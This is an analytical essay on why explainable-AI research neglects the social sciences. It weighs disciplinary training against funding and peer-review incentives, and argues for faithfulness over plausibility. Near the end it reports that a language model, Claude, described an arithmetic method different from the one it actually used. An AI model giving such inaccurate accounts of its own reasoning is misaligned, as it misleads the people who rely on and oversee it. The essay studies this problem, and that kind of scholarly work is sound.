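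Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements but still considered the numerical robot more intelligent, because they associated numbers with an algorithm. Many thought they could use the numbers to repair the robot. "As an engineer, I want to fix things," wrote one. Only a small minority worked out that the robot picked the action with the highest number. Some of the workers were impressed because they could not understand the numbers. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

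"Unwarranted" fairly describes the judgements about intelligence, since one algorithm controlled all three robots, but it is less fair to the students who hoped to diagnose faults. Of the three displays, only the Q-values showed what the robot had computed. A separate language model produced the everyday reasons, using a technique that describes a machine's actions as if a person had performed them. Those reasons were plausible, but the method did not guarantee that they were faithful to the robot's computation. Ehsan and colleagues point out that Q-values don't reveal why the robot valued one action above another, but an engineer could still use them to see whether two actions had nearly tied.

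The students may, however, have differed from the workers before they took any AI course. People who like numbers may be more likely to study AI, and undergraduates at one university differ from online workers in age and circumstances. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that students without AI training would be a good comparison group for later work. The best evidence that training also plays a part is Passi and Jackson's fieldwork, which describes students changing as they learn. Testing the same students before and after an AI course would show its effect more clearly.

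Another result of the experiment fits the wider argument poorly. The AI students' background changed how they read the numbers, but on all five qualities they still preferred the robot that gave reasons. The workers clearly preferred it to the announcing robot only on friendliness. If XAI researchers share these students' tastes and build explanations for themselves, as Miller and colleagues say they do, they should be building systems that give reasons in everyday language.

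### Whether computer scientists consider the question settled

Training could still affect what researchers think an explanation is. Mattioli and colleagues sorted well-known XAI methods into four philosophical groups based on assumptions they found in the original papers. These assumptions concern whether explanations exist independently of people, only in people's minds, or only in relation to something else, and how far anyone can come to know them.

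Their best example is a set of four methods for explaining a neural network's output for an image. All four work backwards through the network from that output and produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered.

| Method | What it assumes about explanations | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The explanation is there in the model, and calculus reveals it | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | The explanation exists, and a good one locates the object in the image | Contemporary realist |
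| Layer-wise relevance propagation | An explanation is a set of pixel scores that add up to roughly the model's output, and a good one looks right to people | Interpretivist |
| Integrated gradients | No image has an explanation of its own, only one relative to a baseline image | Postmodern |

A small technical change can therefore greatly change what counts as an explanation. In the refused-loan example, changing the baseline reduced three reasons to one. Mattioli and colleagues also treat the choice of baseline as important. DeepLIFT explains an output by its difference from a reference output. They call the method postmodern when the reference is arbitrary, but realist when SHAP adapts it and takes the reference from the training data. They warn medical researchers in particular against methods whose assumptions conflict with those of medicine.

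The analysis by Mattioli and colleagues supports the claim that XAI methods contain philosophical assumptions. It also provides the best objection to the claim that computer scientists regard the question of explanation as settled. If their training had settled it, they would all give roughly the same answer, but Mattioli and colleagues found four answers among methods with closely related mathematics. Ehsan and colleagues also report that XAI researchers disagree about what "explainability" means.

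A defender could reply that researchers can disagree without noticing, since each paper may adopt an answer and the question then looks settled to everyone involved. The four image methods also all treat an explanation as something to compute from the model, regardless of what the viewer wanted to know. Miller attacks this assumption. The experiments in the original paper on layer-wise relevance propagation mostly show that its heatmaps look good, which also fits his complaint that researchers trust their own judgement.

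The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a critic can always look for a more general assumption that everyone shares. It also doesn't fit integrated gradients, whose inventors justified the method by the formal properties it satisfies. One such property is that two networks that always give the same outputs should receive the same attributions, even if their implementations differ. The inventors did not treat it as obvious what makes an attribution good, even if none of these properties came from psychology.

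Mattioli and colleagues' evidence is indirect because they inferred assumptions from published papers. A paper might not discuss the nature of explanation because its authors thought the question was settled, thought it was too hard, or ran out of space. Forsythe interviewed her engineers, so she could find out how they thought about knowledge. Mattioli and colleagues also accept that the boundaries between their groups are not always clear.

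### From a settled question to an unread literature

Even if computer scientists did regard the question as settled, some of them have taken a strong interest in other disciplines' work on it. Bruce Buchanan, who had helped to develop MYCIN, worked with Forsythe on an anthropological study of how engineers extract knowledge from experts. Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, told engineers about the pitfalls they had seen in the engineers' interviewing technique and conceptual approach. Miller is a computer scientist too. Menis-Mastromichalakis (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, examined XAI from the perspective of science and technology studies while doing technical doctoral research on XAI.

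These exceptions resemble Mannheim's young man in the city in that each had contact with another discipline. Buchanan worked with an anthropologist, Miller wrote his 2017 paper with the psychologist Piers Howe, and Menis-Mastromichalakis was taking a master's degree in science and technology studies. That contact may have made them notice what their colleagues took for granted. But they may equally have sought it out because they were already interested.

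The field's history raises a harder objection. If computer scientists such as Weiner and Cawsey fitted explanations to their users in the first wave of research, a background in computer science can't alone explain why their successors did not. The disciplinary explanation could still hold if training changed, for instance if AI students once learned more linguistics and psychology than they do now. That is possible, since philosophers and linguists played a larger part in debates about AI before the web, but showing it would require evidence about what AI students studied in each period.

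The argument also does not distinguish between researchers who have never heard of the psychology of explanation and those who know of it but think it irrelevant. Training in computer science could cause either. A good survey is enough for someone who has never heard of Hilton, but it may do little for someone who considers the question closed or who cites the psychology without using it. Miller's survey therefore provides a rough test. If ignorance was the problem, researchers should have begun to use the psychology once they knew about it. If they were taking a particular idea of explanation for granted, citations of the psychology should have increased more than use of it.

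None of this evidence links researchers' training to what they cite. Ehsan and colleagues studied students reading explanations, and Mattioli and colleagues studied methods. Miller and colleagues scored papers for their use of social science but did not relate the scores to what each author had studied. A direct test would record each author's degrees and department for a large sample of XAI papers, score how each paper uses research on explanation, and compare papers on similar topics. It would also have to account for the possibility that people who already care about psychology choose different degrees.

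### Whether the argument applies to social scientists

If training limits what computer scientists notice, it should limit psychologists and sociologists too. Mannheim faced this problem because his own theory also came from a particular social position. He answered that an idea isn't false just because it depends on a standpoint, and that people who know several standpoints can compare them. Forsythe had some claim to know two standpoints, since her parents were computer scientists and she wrote an essay about doing fieldwork in their discipline.

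Critics of technical fields often recommend what their own discipline offers, as Esposito does in arguing for sociology. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst (2011), in *Studying technology use as social practice*, blame many failures of computer systems in healthcare partly on the assumption that a technology has an effect which researchers can measure and then reproduce elsewhere, and they recommend ethnography as the preferred method. They may well be right, but the sociology of knowledge would lead us to expect such recommendations either way. Miller is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because he recommends disciplines other than his own.

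The literature he recommends has its own unexamined assumptions. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews psychological studies in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's attitudes, character or beliefs. Participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited social norms, the difficulty of the task or economic circumstances. To explain why a man robbed a bank, for example, one person might cite his desires and another his poverty. A designer who follows the advice to explain AI systems through beliefs and desires may therefore be adopting a mainly Western habit. Peters and Carman give the example of a tutoring program that tells a student, "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their alternative tells the student that the exercise had suited most other users at the same level.

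Peters and Carman, both philosophers, examined 206 XAI user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022 to find out whether the researchers had considered such differences. In 193 of them, they found no sign that the researchers knew culture might affect how people respond to explanations. Ninety-nine studies didn't report participants' country or region. Of the 107 that did, 87 included only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. Seventy-five of the 107 drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, and 56 of those 75 had sampled a single country or region.

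XAI studies' reliance on WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) participants seems to reflect an assumption that researchers take for granted, but it is poor evidence that training in computer science is to blame. These studies tested explanations on users, as the critics want. Behavioural scientists also rely heavily on WEIRD participants, as Peters and Carman point out. In earlier reviews of research on how people interact with computers and robots, 73% to 75% of papers had tested only WEIRD participants, compared with 81% of the XAI studies that reported a location.

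The critics of XAI generalise in the same way. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews of XAI user studies, and 28 drew conclusions that went beyond any particular sample or population. The standard is strict, since a single broad sentence was enough to put a review in this category. One of their examples is a sentence in Miller's survey about what people rarely expect from an explanation. Another comes from the report by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, who include several psychologists. They mention cultural differences in the preference for simple or complex explanations, but state on the same page that people tend to prefer complex ones when they can compare the two.

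Peters and Carman did not establish that these generalisations are wrong. None of the 206 studies compared how people respond to the two styles of explanation, so the cultural difference might disappear for explanations of machines. The analogy with human behaviour is also loose. They class feature attributions as explanations by internal factors, but an attribution that cites a loan applicant's debt refers to the applicant's circumstances, not to anything like a belief or desire. They also did not compare user studies by psychologists with those by computer scientists, which would show whether training in social science makes researchers more careful about whom their conclusions cover.

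## The case that incentives and outside demands explain the gap better

On this rival account, researchers neglect the social sciences because of the demands and rewards they work under, and people with different degrees would do much the same in their place. A computer scientist can read Hilton, find him convincing and still publish another list of feature contributions. The funder may have asked for one, the reviewers may know how to judge one, and the group may have had no time for anything else.

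### The CNIL study

Three researchers at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, blame outside demands for a related problem: XAI has produced a great many methods and agreed on none of them. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, analysed over 16,000 publications from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and looked at what the leading authors had published before. These are their main results:

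| What they examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The 100 most-cited XAI authors | Nearly 60% had published nothing on deep learning before they worked on XAI |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 10 appear in the XAI data, and only one among the authors of the 100 most-cited XAI publications |
| Literature reviews | Their share is at least five times that in comparable computer-science topics |
| Disciplines | Computer science produces the most XAI publications and medicine the second most |
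| Vocabulary | "Explainable AI" and similar terms spread suddenly from 2016 and gradually replaced "interpretability" |

Berkouk and his co-authors also looked in the most-cited publications for the reasons people gave for doing the work. DARPA had posed the engineering problem of letting people understand and manage systems that performed well but were opaque. Authors soon added that users would not accept AI without explanations. From 2017 they cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and they also mentioned fairness and accountability.

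Berkouk and colleagues interpret XAI as a subordinate "frontier" between the researchers who build AI models and everyone who wants something from those models, such as regulators, companies and the public. In their view, XAI researchers answer the criticism and so shield the model builders from it, without anyone planning this. Each new demand calls for a new kind of explanation, so methods multiply, and researchers gain little by settling which are sound. The many literature reviews then help outsiders find a method. Berkouk and colleagues call all this a hypothesis and discuss what would follow if someone confirmed it.

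The figures fit the hypothesis, but most of them have other possible explanations. *A new project on explainable artificial intelligence* (Pialat, 2024) lists the search terms at an earlier stage, when the collection held about 12,000 papers. They are mostly names for the field, such as "explainable AI" and "model interpretability", and do not include "feature attribution", "saliency map" or "mechanistic interpretability". A review will almost always use the field's name, while a paper on a new attribution method may not, so the search probably found reviews more reliably than papers on new methods. It could also have missed prominent deep-learning researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks under another label.

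The figure of 10 in 100 also needs a comparison. If only five of the same 100 people had published on robotics, XAI would look fairly popular among them. The claim that explanations act as a shield needs cases where an explanation deflected criticism, such as a hospital that stopped objecting to a system once it came with heatmaps. Berkouk and colleagues offer no such case.

Their thesis concerns why XAI lacks agreed foundations, and they did not measure how much psychology anyone used. Still, it suggests a reason for the neglect. A bank that must show it can explain its decisions needs an explanation to put in its letters to applicants. Unless somebody checks whether applicants understand the letters, the bank has little reason to pay to find out, and researchers who supply the bank have little reason to read psychologists such as Hilton.

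What outsiders ask for therefore matters as much as whether they ask. DARPA wanted explanations that helped a system's users, and it made user studies central to judging the results. About 12,700 people had taken part in them by the end of the programme, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, slides by its programme manager, Turek. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the other 10,800 did it alone, for example on Mechanical Turk. Computer scientists evidently can test explanations on people when a funder wants them to and pays for it. This is good evidence that incentives affect testing, though DARPA chose the teams and may have chosen ones that were already willing.

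People mention regulation less when they describe their own projects. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Twenty said more trust in the system and 18 said debugging, but only three mentioned complying with rules. The survey was small, and someone may well work on trust because their employer is worried about regulators.

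### Leading authors who came from elsewhere

The CNIL study both supports and complicates the argument that the field's disciplinary makeup explains the gap. It supports the argument by supplying a count that the critics usually leave out. In *The field of explainable AI*, a conference abstract about the same project, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2024) report that most of the publications come from computer science and generally treat XAI as a technical problem.

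Many of the leading XAI authors were new to deep learning, which complicates the disciplinary explanation. If XAI had simply inherited the habits of deep-learning researchers, we would expect deep-learning researchers to lead it. We should also expect to find many people in XAI like Mannheim's young man who moves to the city and stops taking the ways of thinking he grew up with for granted.

But the newcomers had not moved very far, since most came from other parts of computer science and some from fields that apply AI, such as medicine. Berkouk and colleagues write that the major figures often come from outside AI, but their number does not show this because it measures whether researchers had a background in deep learning. Deep learning took off around 2012 and XAI around 2016. Someone who spent those four years on decision trees or Bayesian statistics would count as having no such background,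 yet might have worked on AI for a whole career. Moving from decision trees to explaining neural networks gives a researcher no particular reason to learn that philosophers disagree about what an explanation is.

The finding therefore rules out the narrow argument that deep learning's own culture is to blame, but it does little to weaken Miller's broader argument about computer scientists in general. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) is relevant to the broader argument because it reports that a growing proportion of XAI papers have authors who usually publish in two or more distinct fields. If narrow training is the problem, these papers should draw on research on explanation more than other XAI papers do, at least where the second field is psychology or philosophy rather than, say, engineering.

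### Doable problems

Outside demands reach researchers through grants, staff and deadlines. The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how these affect the choice of research problem in American cancer laboratories of the 1980s, where many scientists turned to cancer genes at about the same time. The National Institutes of Health listed 54 projects on such genes in 1983 and funded 648 in 1987. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura (1988) argued that scientists look for "doable" problems, meaning problems that they can solve with the money, skills and equipment they can get, that will yield publications before the next grant application, and that other people will care about. Arranging all this takes a lot of planning and negotiating, which sociologists call articulation work.

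Research on cancer genes became doable because the theory came with standard laboratory techniques for testing it, a combination Fujimura called a package. Laboratories could adopt the package without much trial and error, and established scientists with other specialities did so. By 1984 many were joining mainly because others had. Their original training did not stop them from changing direction once the change was easy enough.

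Feature attribution resembles such a package. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used it. As reasons for choosing a method, 18 mentioned easy implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and ten rigorous research behind it. The resemblance is imperfect, because those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques, too many to count as a standard. But a programmer can install SHAP in a minute, while a group that wants to use Grice's maxims has to work out for itself what "say no more than the listener needs" means for a credit model.

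Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, applied Fujimura's account to computer scientists who work on fairness. In their imaginary example from XAI, a PhD student wants to test an explanation method on users. At the level of the experiment, the student has to design the study, recruit participants and find recording equipment. At the level of the laboratory, the student needs a supervisor with time for the project and help from an expert in user research. In the wider field, other computer scientists have to accept both the explanation method and user studies as a way of assessing it. Even if the student knows the psychology well, the study can fail at any of these levels, for example because the supervisor is too busy.

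The main evidence comes from interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe in 2022. Several wanted to do more socially informed research and described the obstacles. One said projects typically ended before any real end user had tried the software. Another had planned to study how users saw a system, but recruiting them was too much work, so he asked his colleagues instead. This result fits Miller's account, but the researcher knew his colleagues were stand-ins for users and chose them because they were easy to reach.

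A third interviewee sent PhD students with no training in ethnography to partner organisations for "short ethnographic studies" that lasted a few days. A lack of time could explain this, but so could a computer scientist's idea of what ethnography involves. Other remarks point more clearly to a disciplinary outlook. One professor thought that computer scientists should answer computational and statistical questions and leave political ones alone, and another complained that colleagues treated fairness as just another machine-learning problem.

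Fahimi and colleagues accordingly say the gap is "not (only)" a matter of disciplines. Their account makes the two explanations hard to separate, because whether a problem is doable depends partly on skills and staff. A user study is easier for a psychology laboratory, where someone already knows how to run one. Computer scientists' training can thus hold them back even when they see the need for such a study. Hiring a psychologist would help, but one interviewee described projects where the team was more or less fixed from the start, because the people were already there and needed work.

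The interviews covered only ten people, most of them from the same EU-funded project. They may also have preferred to blame a lack of time rather than a lack of interest. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that interviews capture people's later rationalisations, and recommend watching researchers at work, as Forsythe did.

The interviews also weaken the CNIL thesis a little. Berkouk and colleagues contrast XAI with fairness research, where proofs that certain goals are incompatible have given researchers a common framework. They attribute XAI's lack of one to its dependence on outside demands. But fairness researchers face such demands too. One interviewee said a company had become interested in his techniques because of the law, and compared this to privacy, which companies had ignored until there were rules about it. If both fields face outside demands and only fairness research has a common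 framework, those demands cannot fully explain why XAI lacks one.

### Slow studies and new methods

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes the difficulty of testing on people during a project by an Oregon State University team in DARPA's programme. The team built a system that picks out a few visual concepts from an image classifier and shows them to users. Like most machine-learning systems, it had settings to tune, and the researchers often wanted to try thousands of combinations. They considered showing explanations to users the proper way to evaluate them, but could not run a user study for every combination. They therefore invented automatic measures, such as how well the simplified concepts reproduced the classifier's outputs.

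They did run user studies later. In one, non-experts learned to tell similar species of gull apart, and explanations raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. In another, on breast cancer cells, participants working without help soon did almost as well as the network, so the explanations made no difference. The second result is useful, but such results are hard to publish. The team complains that computer science discourages papers on large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because these papers contain no new method. They point out that drug research journals do publish trials in which a promising drug fails.

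*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also notes that user studies take so much time and money that researchers usually wait until a system is a late prototype. By then they have chosen the form of the explanation, and can use the study for little more than deciding whether to keep it. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of recent XAI papers at three leading machine-learning conferences propose new methods. They suspect that the expense and slowness of user studies put researchers off, but describe their evidence as anecdotal.

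The data on what reviewers reward are better, because ICLR, one of those conferences, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers mentioned for 4,000 papers, and tested which labels predicted the scores. Complaints about novelty and contribution were the strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.47 against 0.32 for complaints about experiments. When reviewers did criticise experiments, they mostly wanted stronger baselines, more datasets or tests that remove one component at a time, none of which requires recruiting participants.

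These are correlations, and they cover machine learning as a whole, where most papers have no reason to involve users. User studies of explanations do get published somewhere. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 52 publications with user studies of heatmaps (saliency maps). The user study was the main contribution in 48% of them and an addition to a technical paper in the rest. The review could not include studies that researchers never ran or could not publish, so the Oregon State complaint may still be true of machine-learning conferences.

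Incentives and outside demands explain the shortage of user studies better than they explain the shortage of psychology. Borrowing a finding requires no participants, and citing Hilton takes only an afternoon's reading. An algorithm that asked loan applicants for a foil would also count as a new method, which reviewers are said to reward. The time and expense of user studies also don't explain well why four papers in the 2017 scan tested explanations on people but cited no qualifying research, though four papers are too few to settle much.

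A defender of the incentives account could answer that borrowing from psychology takes more work than it seems to. Someone has to find the right literature, notice that psychologists disagree about it and turn it into code. The new algorithm may then score no better than its rivals on the automatic measures, because nobody designed those measures to detect whether an explanation suits its listener. This is a reasonable explanation of why researchers don't use psychology, but it doesn't explain why they would fail to mention it.

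### Predictions that would separate the explanations

Miller's rough test from the previous section does not help decide between the two accounts. If citations of psychology rise but its use does not, researchers may be taking their own idea of explanation for granted, or they may be citing psychology because that is easy and not using it because that takes more work. The two accounts differ more in what they predict when a researcher's circumstances change but their training does not, or the reverse.

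| Change | If training matters most | If incentives matter most |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-learning conference requires user studies | Computer scientists run them, but test their own idea of a good explanation | The studies become good once reviewers score their quality |
| A computer scientist writes for a conference on human-computer interaction | The paper uses about as much psychology as the author's others | It uses more psychology and more user testing |
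| A psychologist writes for a machine-learning conference | The paper still starts from research on how people explain | It looks like its neighbours, with a new method and automatic measures |
| Someone releases free software that turns a psychological finding into a method | Few computer scientists see why they would need it | Many adopt it quickly |

A requirement alone would probably produce weak studies, whichever explanation is right. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its broader impact on society. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers and found that 90% made some attempt, although authors could write that the requirement did not apply. The average statement was 169 words long. Ashurst and colleagues blame thin guidance and a lack of incentives to engage deeply. The organisers replaced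 the separate statement with a checklist the next year. Authors may also have written so little because they had never learned to think about the subject. A quarter of the papers on theory opted out, compared with 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning, but the theorists also had less to discuss.

An informative version of the experiment would therefore change what reviewers reward. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask conferences to treat evaluation design and work on how people use explanations as contributions in their own right. If a conference did this and researchers who publish there soon began running careful studies based on the psychological literature, it would be hard to argue that their training had been the main obstacle. If they instead ran large, well-funded studies that asked users only whether they liked heatmap explanations, training would look more important.

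Comparing conferences as they are now is less useful. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, but different people attend those, so either incentives or disciplinary makeup could explain the difference. Comparing the same authors' papers at both kinds of conference would remove most of the problem. Authors might still save their psychological work for the audience that wants it, but that would support the incentives explanation.

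Psychologists' papers at machine-learning conferences are harder to interpret, because reviewers choose which ones appear. If reviewers reject those without a new method, the published papers will look conventional even if no psychologist has changed how they work. A fair test has to include rejected submissions, which ICLR publishes with their review scores. Researchers could use them to check whether psychologists' XAI papers differ from computer scientists' at submission, or only among accepted papers.

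## The case that explainable AI needs less social science than its critics say

Some researchers give reasons to doubt that neglecting the social sciences has left XAI worse off. Explanations of the gap assume that it has, whether they blame researchers' training or their incentives. These researchers worry that explanations modelled on the ones people give each other may be easier to believe without being any truer. Few of them reject social science outright, and several would accept much of Miller's criticism.

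### Faithfulness before plausibility

Suppose the lender in the earlier example tells the applicant that it refused the loan because of a missed card payment. The applicant did miss one. The explanation is short and concerns something abnormal that the applicant controlled, so it has several of the properties that Hilton and Miller describe. But it is false, because the lender's formula contains only income, debt and years in the job. The applicant pays every bill on time for a year and applies again. The lender approves the loan because the applicant now has three years in the job instead of two, which raises their score from 4 to 5, but the approval seems to confirm the false explanation.

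*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), is the standard statement of the problem. They ask researchers to define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility, and warn that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons the judge takes to be the model's own. Reasons that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome, since nothing prompts the judge to doubt them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that most papers did not specify which property was the goal, and they list the original SHAP paper among those that blur the distinction. A year earlier, *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had described an apparent consensus that good explanations overlap with human intuitions.

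Jacovi and Goldberg argue that user studies can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing and would make better decisions, so the explanations would succeed in a well-run experiment even though the highlighting never reflects how the model reached its answer.

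In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) worries that selecting methods by how well they score in user studies could move the field from descriptive explanations towards persuasive ones. In Herman's terms, descriptive explanations match the model as closely as their format allows, while persuasive ones give up some accuracy to suit the user. Users understand a model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations, so an explanation may score well in a study because it agrees with a mistaken user. If only the best-scoring methods get published and other researchers copy them, the field could drift towards persuasion without anyone intending it.

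One of Herman's proposals is to put the user's expectations into the mathematics, where designers can see them. The explanation then pays a penalty for each prediction that differs from what the user expected:

$$C_{user}\sum_i \left(y_{user}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{expl}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here $C_{user}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a designer adds this penalty to the usual one, the squared distance between the explanation and the model, and the applicant who scored 4 had expected an 8. With $C_{user}$ at 1, the explanation with the lowest total penalty implies a score of 6. That is above the lender's threshold, so the explanation would describe an approval the applicant never received. A designer who sees this can lower $C_{user}$. An ordinary user study may also pull explanations toward what users expect, but nobody knows how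 strongly.

Faithfulness is also far from solved as a technical problem. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) supports post-hoc methods but cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that feature attribution methods such as SHAP can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. It seems reasonable to fix this before studying how best to word the results. Researchers can do much of this work without participants. In erasure, a test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, researchers delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Deleting the missed payment from the applicant's file would leave the score at 4, showing that the stated reason was false. The test is imperfect because it assumes that inputs contribute independently of each other, which is true of the lender's formula but not of most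 neural networks.

Erasure can rule out the missed payment, but it doesn't show which of the several answers that are true of the formula to give. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so always loses information. Whoever designs the explanation has to choose what to leave out, and research on foils and on how people select causes addresses that choice. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases but insufficient, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to be useful.

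Designers who know only the technical tests could reject a good explanation. By one criterion in Jacovi and Goldberg's survey, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. A system that let applicants choose their own foil would fail this test, because it would give the same person one reason or three depending on the question. The obvious fix is to count the question as part of the input, but a designer who has read Lipton is more likely to think of it.

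Herman's idea of persuasion also covers both leaving things out and getting them wrong. If a researcher cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10, the shorter tree will probably give different results for some cases, which makes it less faithful. Telling the applicant that only debt separates them from their friend leaves out most of the formula but gets nothing wrong. Most of Miller's advice about selecting causes concerns omissions of this kind. His remark that a less likely explanation may sometimes win more trust isn't about omission, and the example of the judge is a good argument against it.

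### Engineers and scientists as the audience

Refused applicants and judges are laypeople when it comes to the model, but many users of explanations are not. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Computer scientists usually want to understand the model. A biologist may want to understand the phenomenon, and can accept a rough account of the network if it suggests a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

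Some explanations go to another algorithm rather than a person, so Grice's maxims don't apply to them. *Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes a version of SHAP that can score hundreds of millions of points in a fluid. In work on reducing drag, engineers used such scores to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then used those structures to set the reward for an algorithm learning to control the flow.

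When scientists do read the result, they often want the simplest equation that fits. A method called SINDy searches a library of candidate terms for the fewest that describe how a system changes over time. The preference for simple equations resembles the preference for fewer causes that Lombrozo found in her participants, but it has a different justification. Simpler equations tend to hold up better under new conditions, and scientists can test whether they do.

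Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have specialised questions too. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that many of these questions are ultimately about what information a network holds and what it uses. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want XAI to put people at its centre, direct their criticism at methods presented as useful to someone, and largely exempt research on model internals done mainly for scientific understanding.

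That exemption covers less than it once did. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had moved away from trying to understand networks fully and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Once a team uses its findings to decide whether a model is misbehaving, the findings have users who can misread them.

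Technical users do misread explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven people with machine-learning experience a model that predicted who earned over $50,000 in US census data from 1994. Some got explanations from SHAP, while others got a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and needs no second algorithm to explain it. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predictions jump at that age. Only four of the eleven noticed anything odd. One who saw the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average they caught 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

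Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 data scientists. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% could accurately describe what its score axis measured. Some participants saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important inputs appear the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but were about as willing to deploy it.

A defender of technical XAI could still find some support in the survey for the view that the field can improve without a theory of everyday explanation. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also read the additive model more accurately than SHAP, so the choice of technique made a difference. Better teaching might help as well. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), based on interviews with ten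 practitioners, concludes that even experienced ones need well-designed tutorials.

Some of the mistakes, however, had social causes that a clearer axis label would not fix. Several of the eleven trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and one reasoned that SHAP "must be doing something right". Kaur (2024) also cites studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused and over-trusted such tools, so the difference between engineers and other audiences may be smaller than assumed in this argument. Kaur and colleagues did not test an explanation based on Hilton or Grice, so the evidence is better for testing explanations on engineers than for using psychology to design explanations.

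Specialists in model internals have made similar mistakes. They look for patterns of activity across neurons, called features, and name each one after the concept it seems to represent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God". But such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to unrelated text. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now argues that the field made the opposite mistake about individual neurons. He thinks most neurons in large models represent one central concept, and that he and others misread the evidence when they concluded that neurons mix unrelated ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, found specialists divided over how much this changes. Whoever is right, experts have misread what they saw inside networks.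 But they discovered the errors by looking more closely at the networks, without help from psychologists.

### Whether machines should explain as people do

People are often wrong about why they did something. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. Without realizing it, they had left out something that influenced their choice. An engineer who treats human explanation as the standard risks building a machine that also misreports the reasons for its decisions.

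Language models learn from human writing and already give explanations that resemble human ones. In research reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia, Anthropic traced how its model Claude does arithmetic and found that it works towards an approximate answer and the final one in parallel, but describes a different method. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that justifications that mimic human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding, and that saying a network is "attending" to something may obscure what it computes.

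Research on how people explain each other's behaviour may also apply poorly to AI systems. Such explanations often cite beliefs and desires, and the lender's formula has neither. An applicant told that "the system believed you were a risk" learns less than one shown the sum 8 − 6 + 2 = 4, and may think the system holds an opinion they could argue with.

The critics can answer that psychologists discovered, in the stockings study, that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. Social science covers how people deceive themselves and trust the wrong things as well as how they explain, and a designer who had read Nisbett and Wilson would be slower to accept a chatbot's account of itself. Much of what Miller recommends also concerns the listener, who is human however strange the machine is. Advice to describe machines in terms of beliefs and desires is harder to defend. Even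 the findings about listeners need checking, because people may expect something different from software than from a loan officer.

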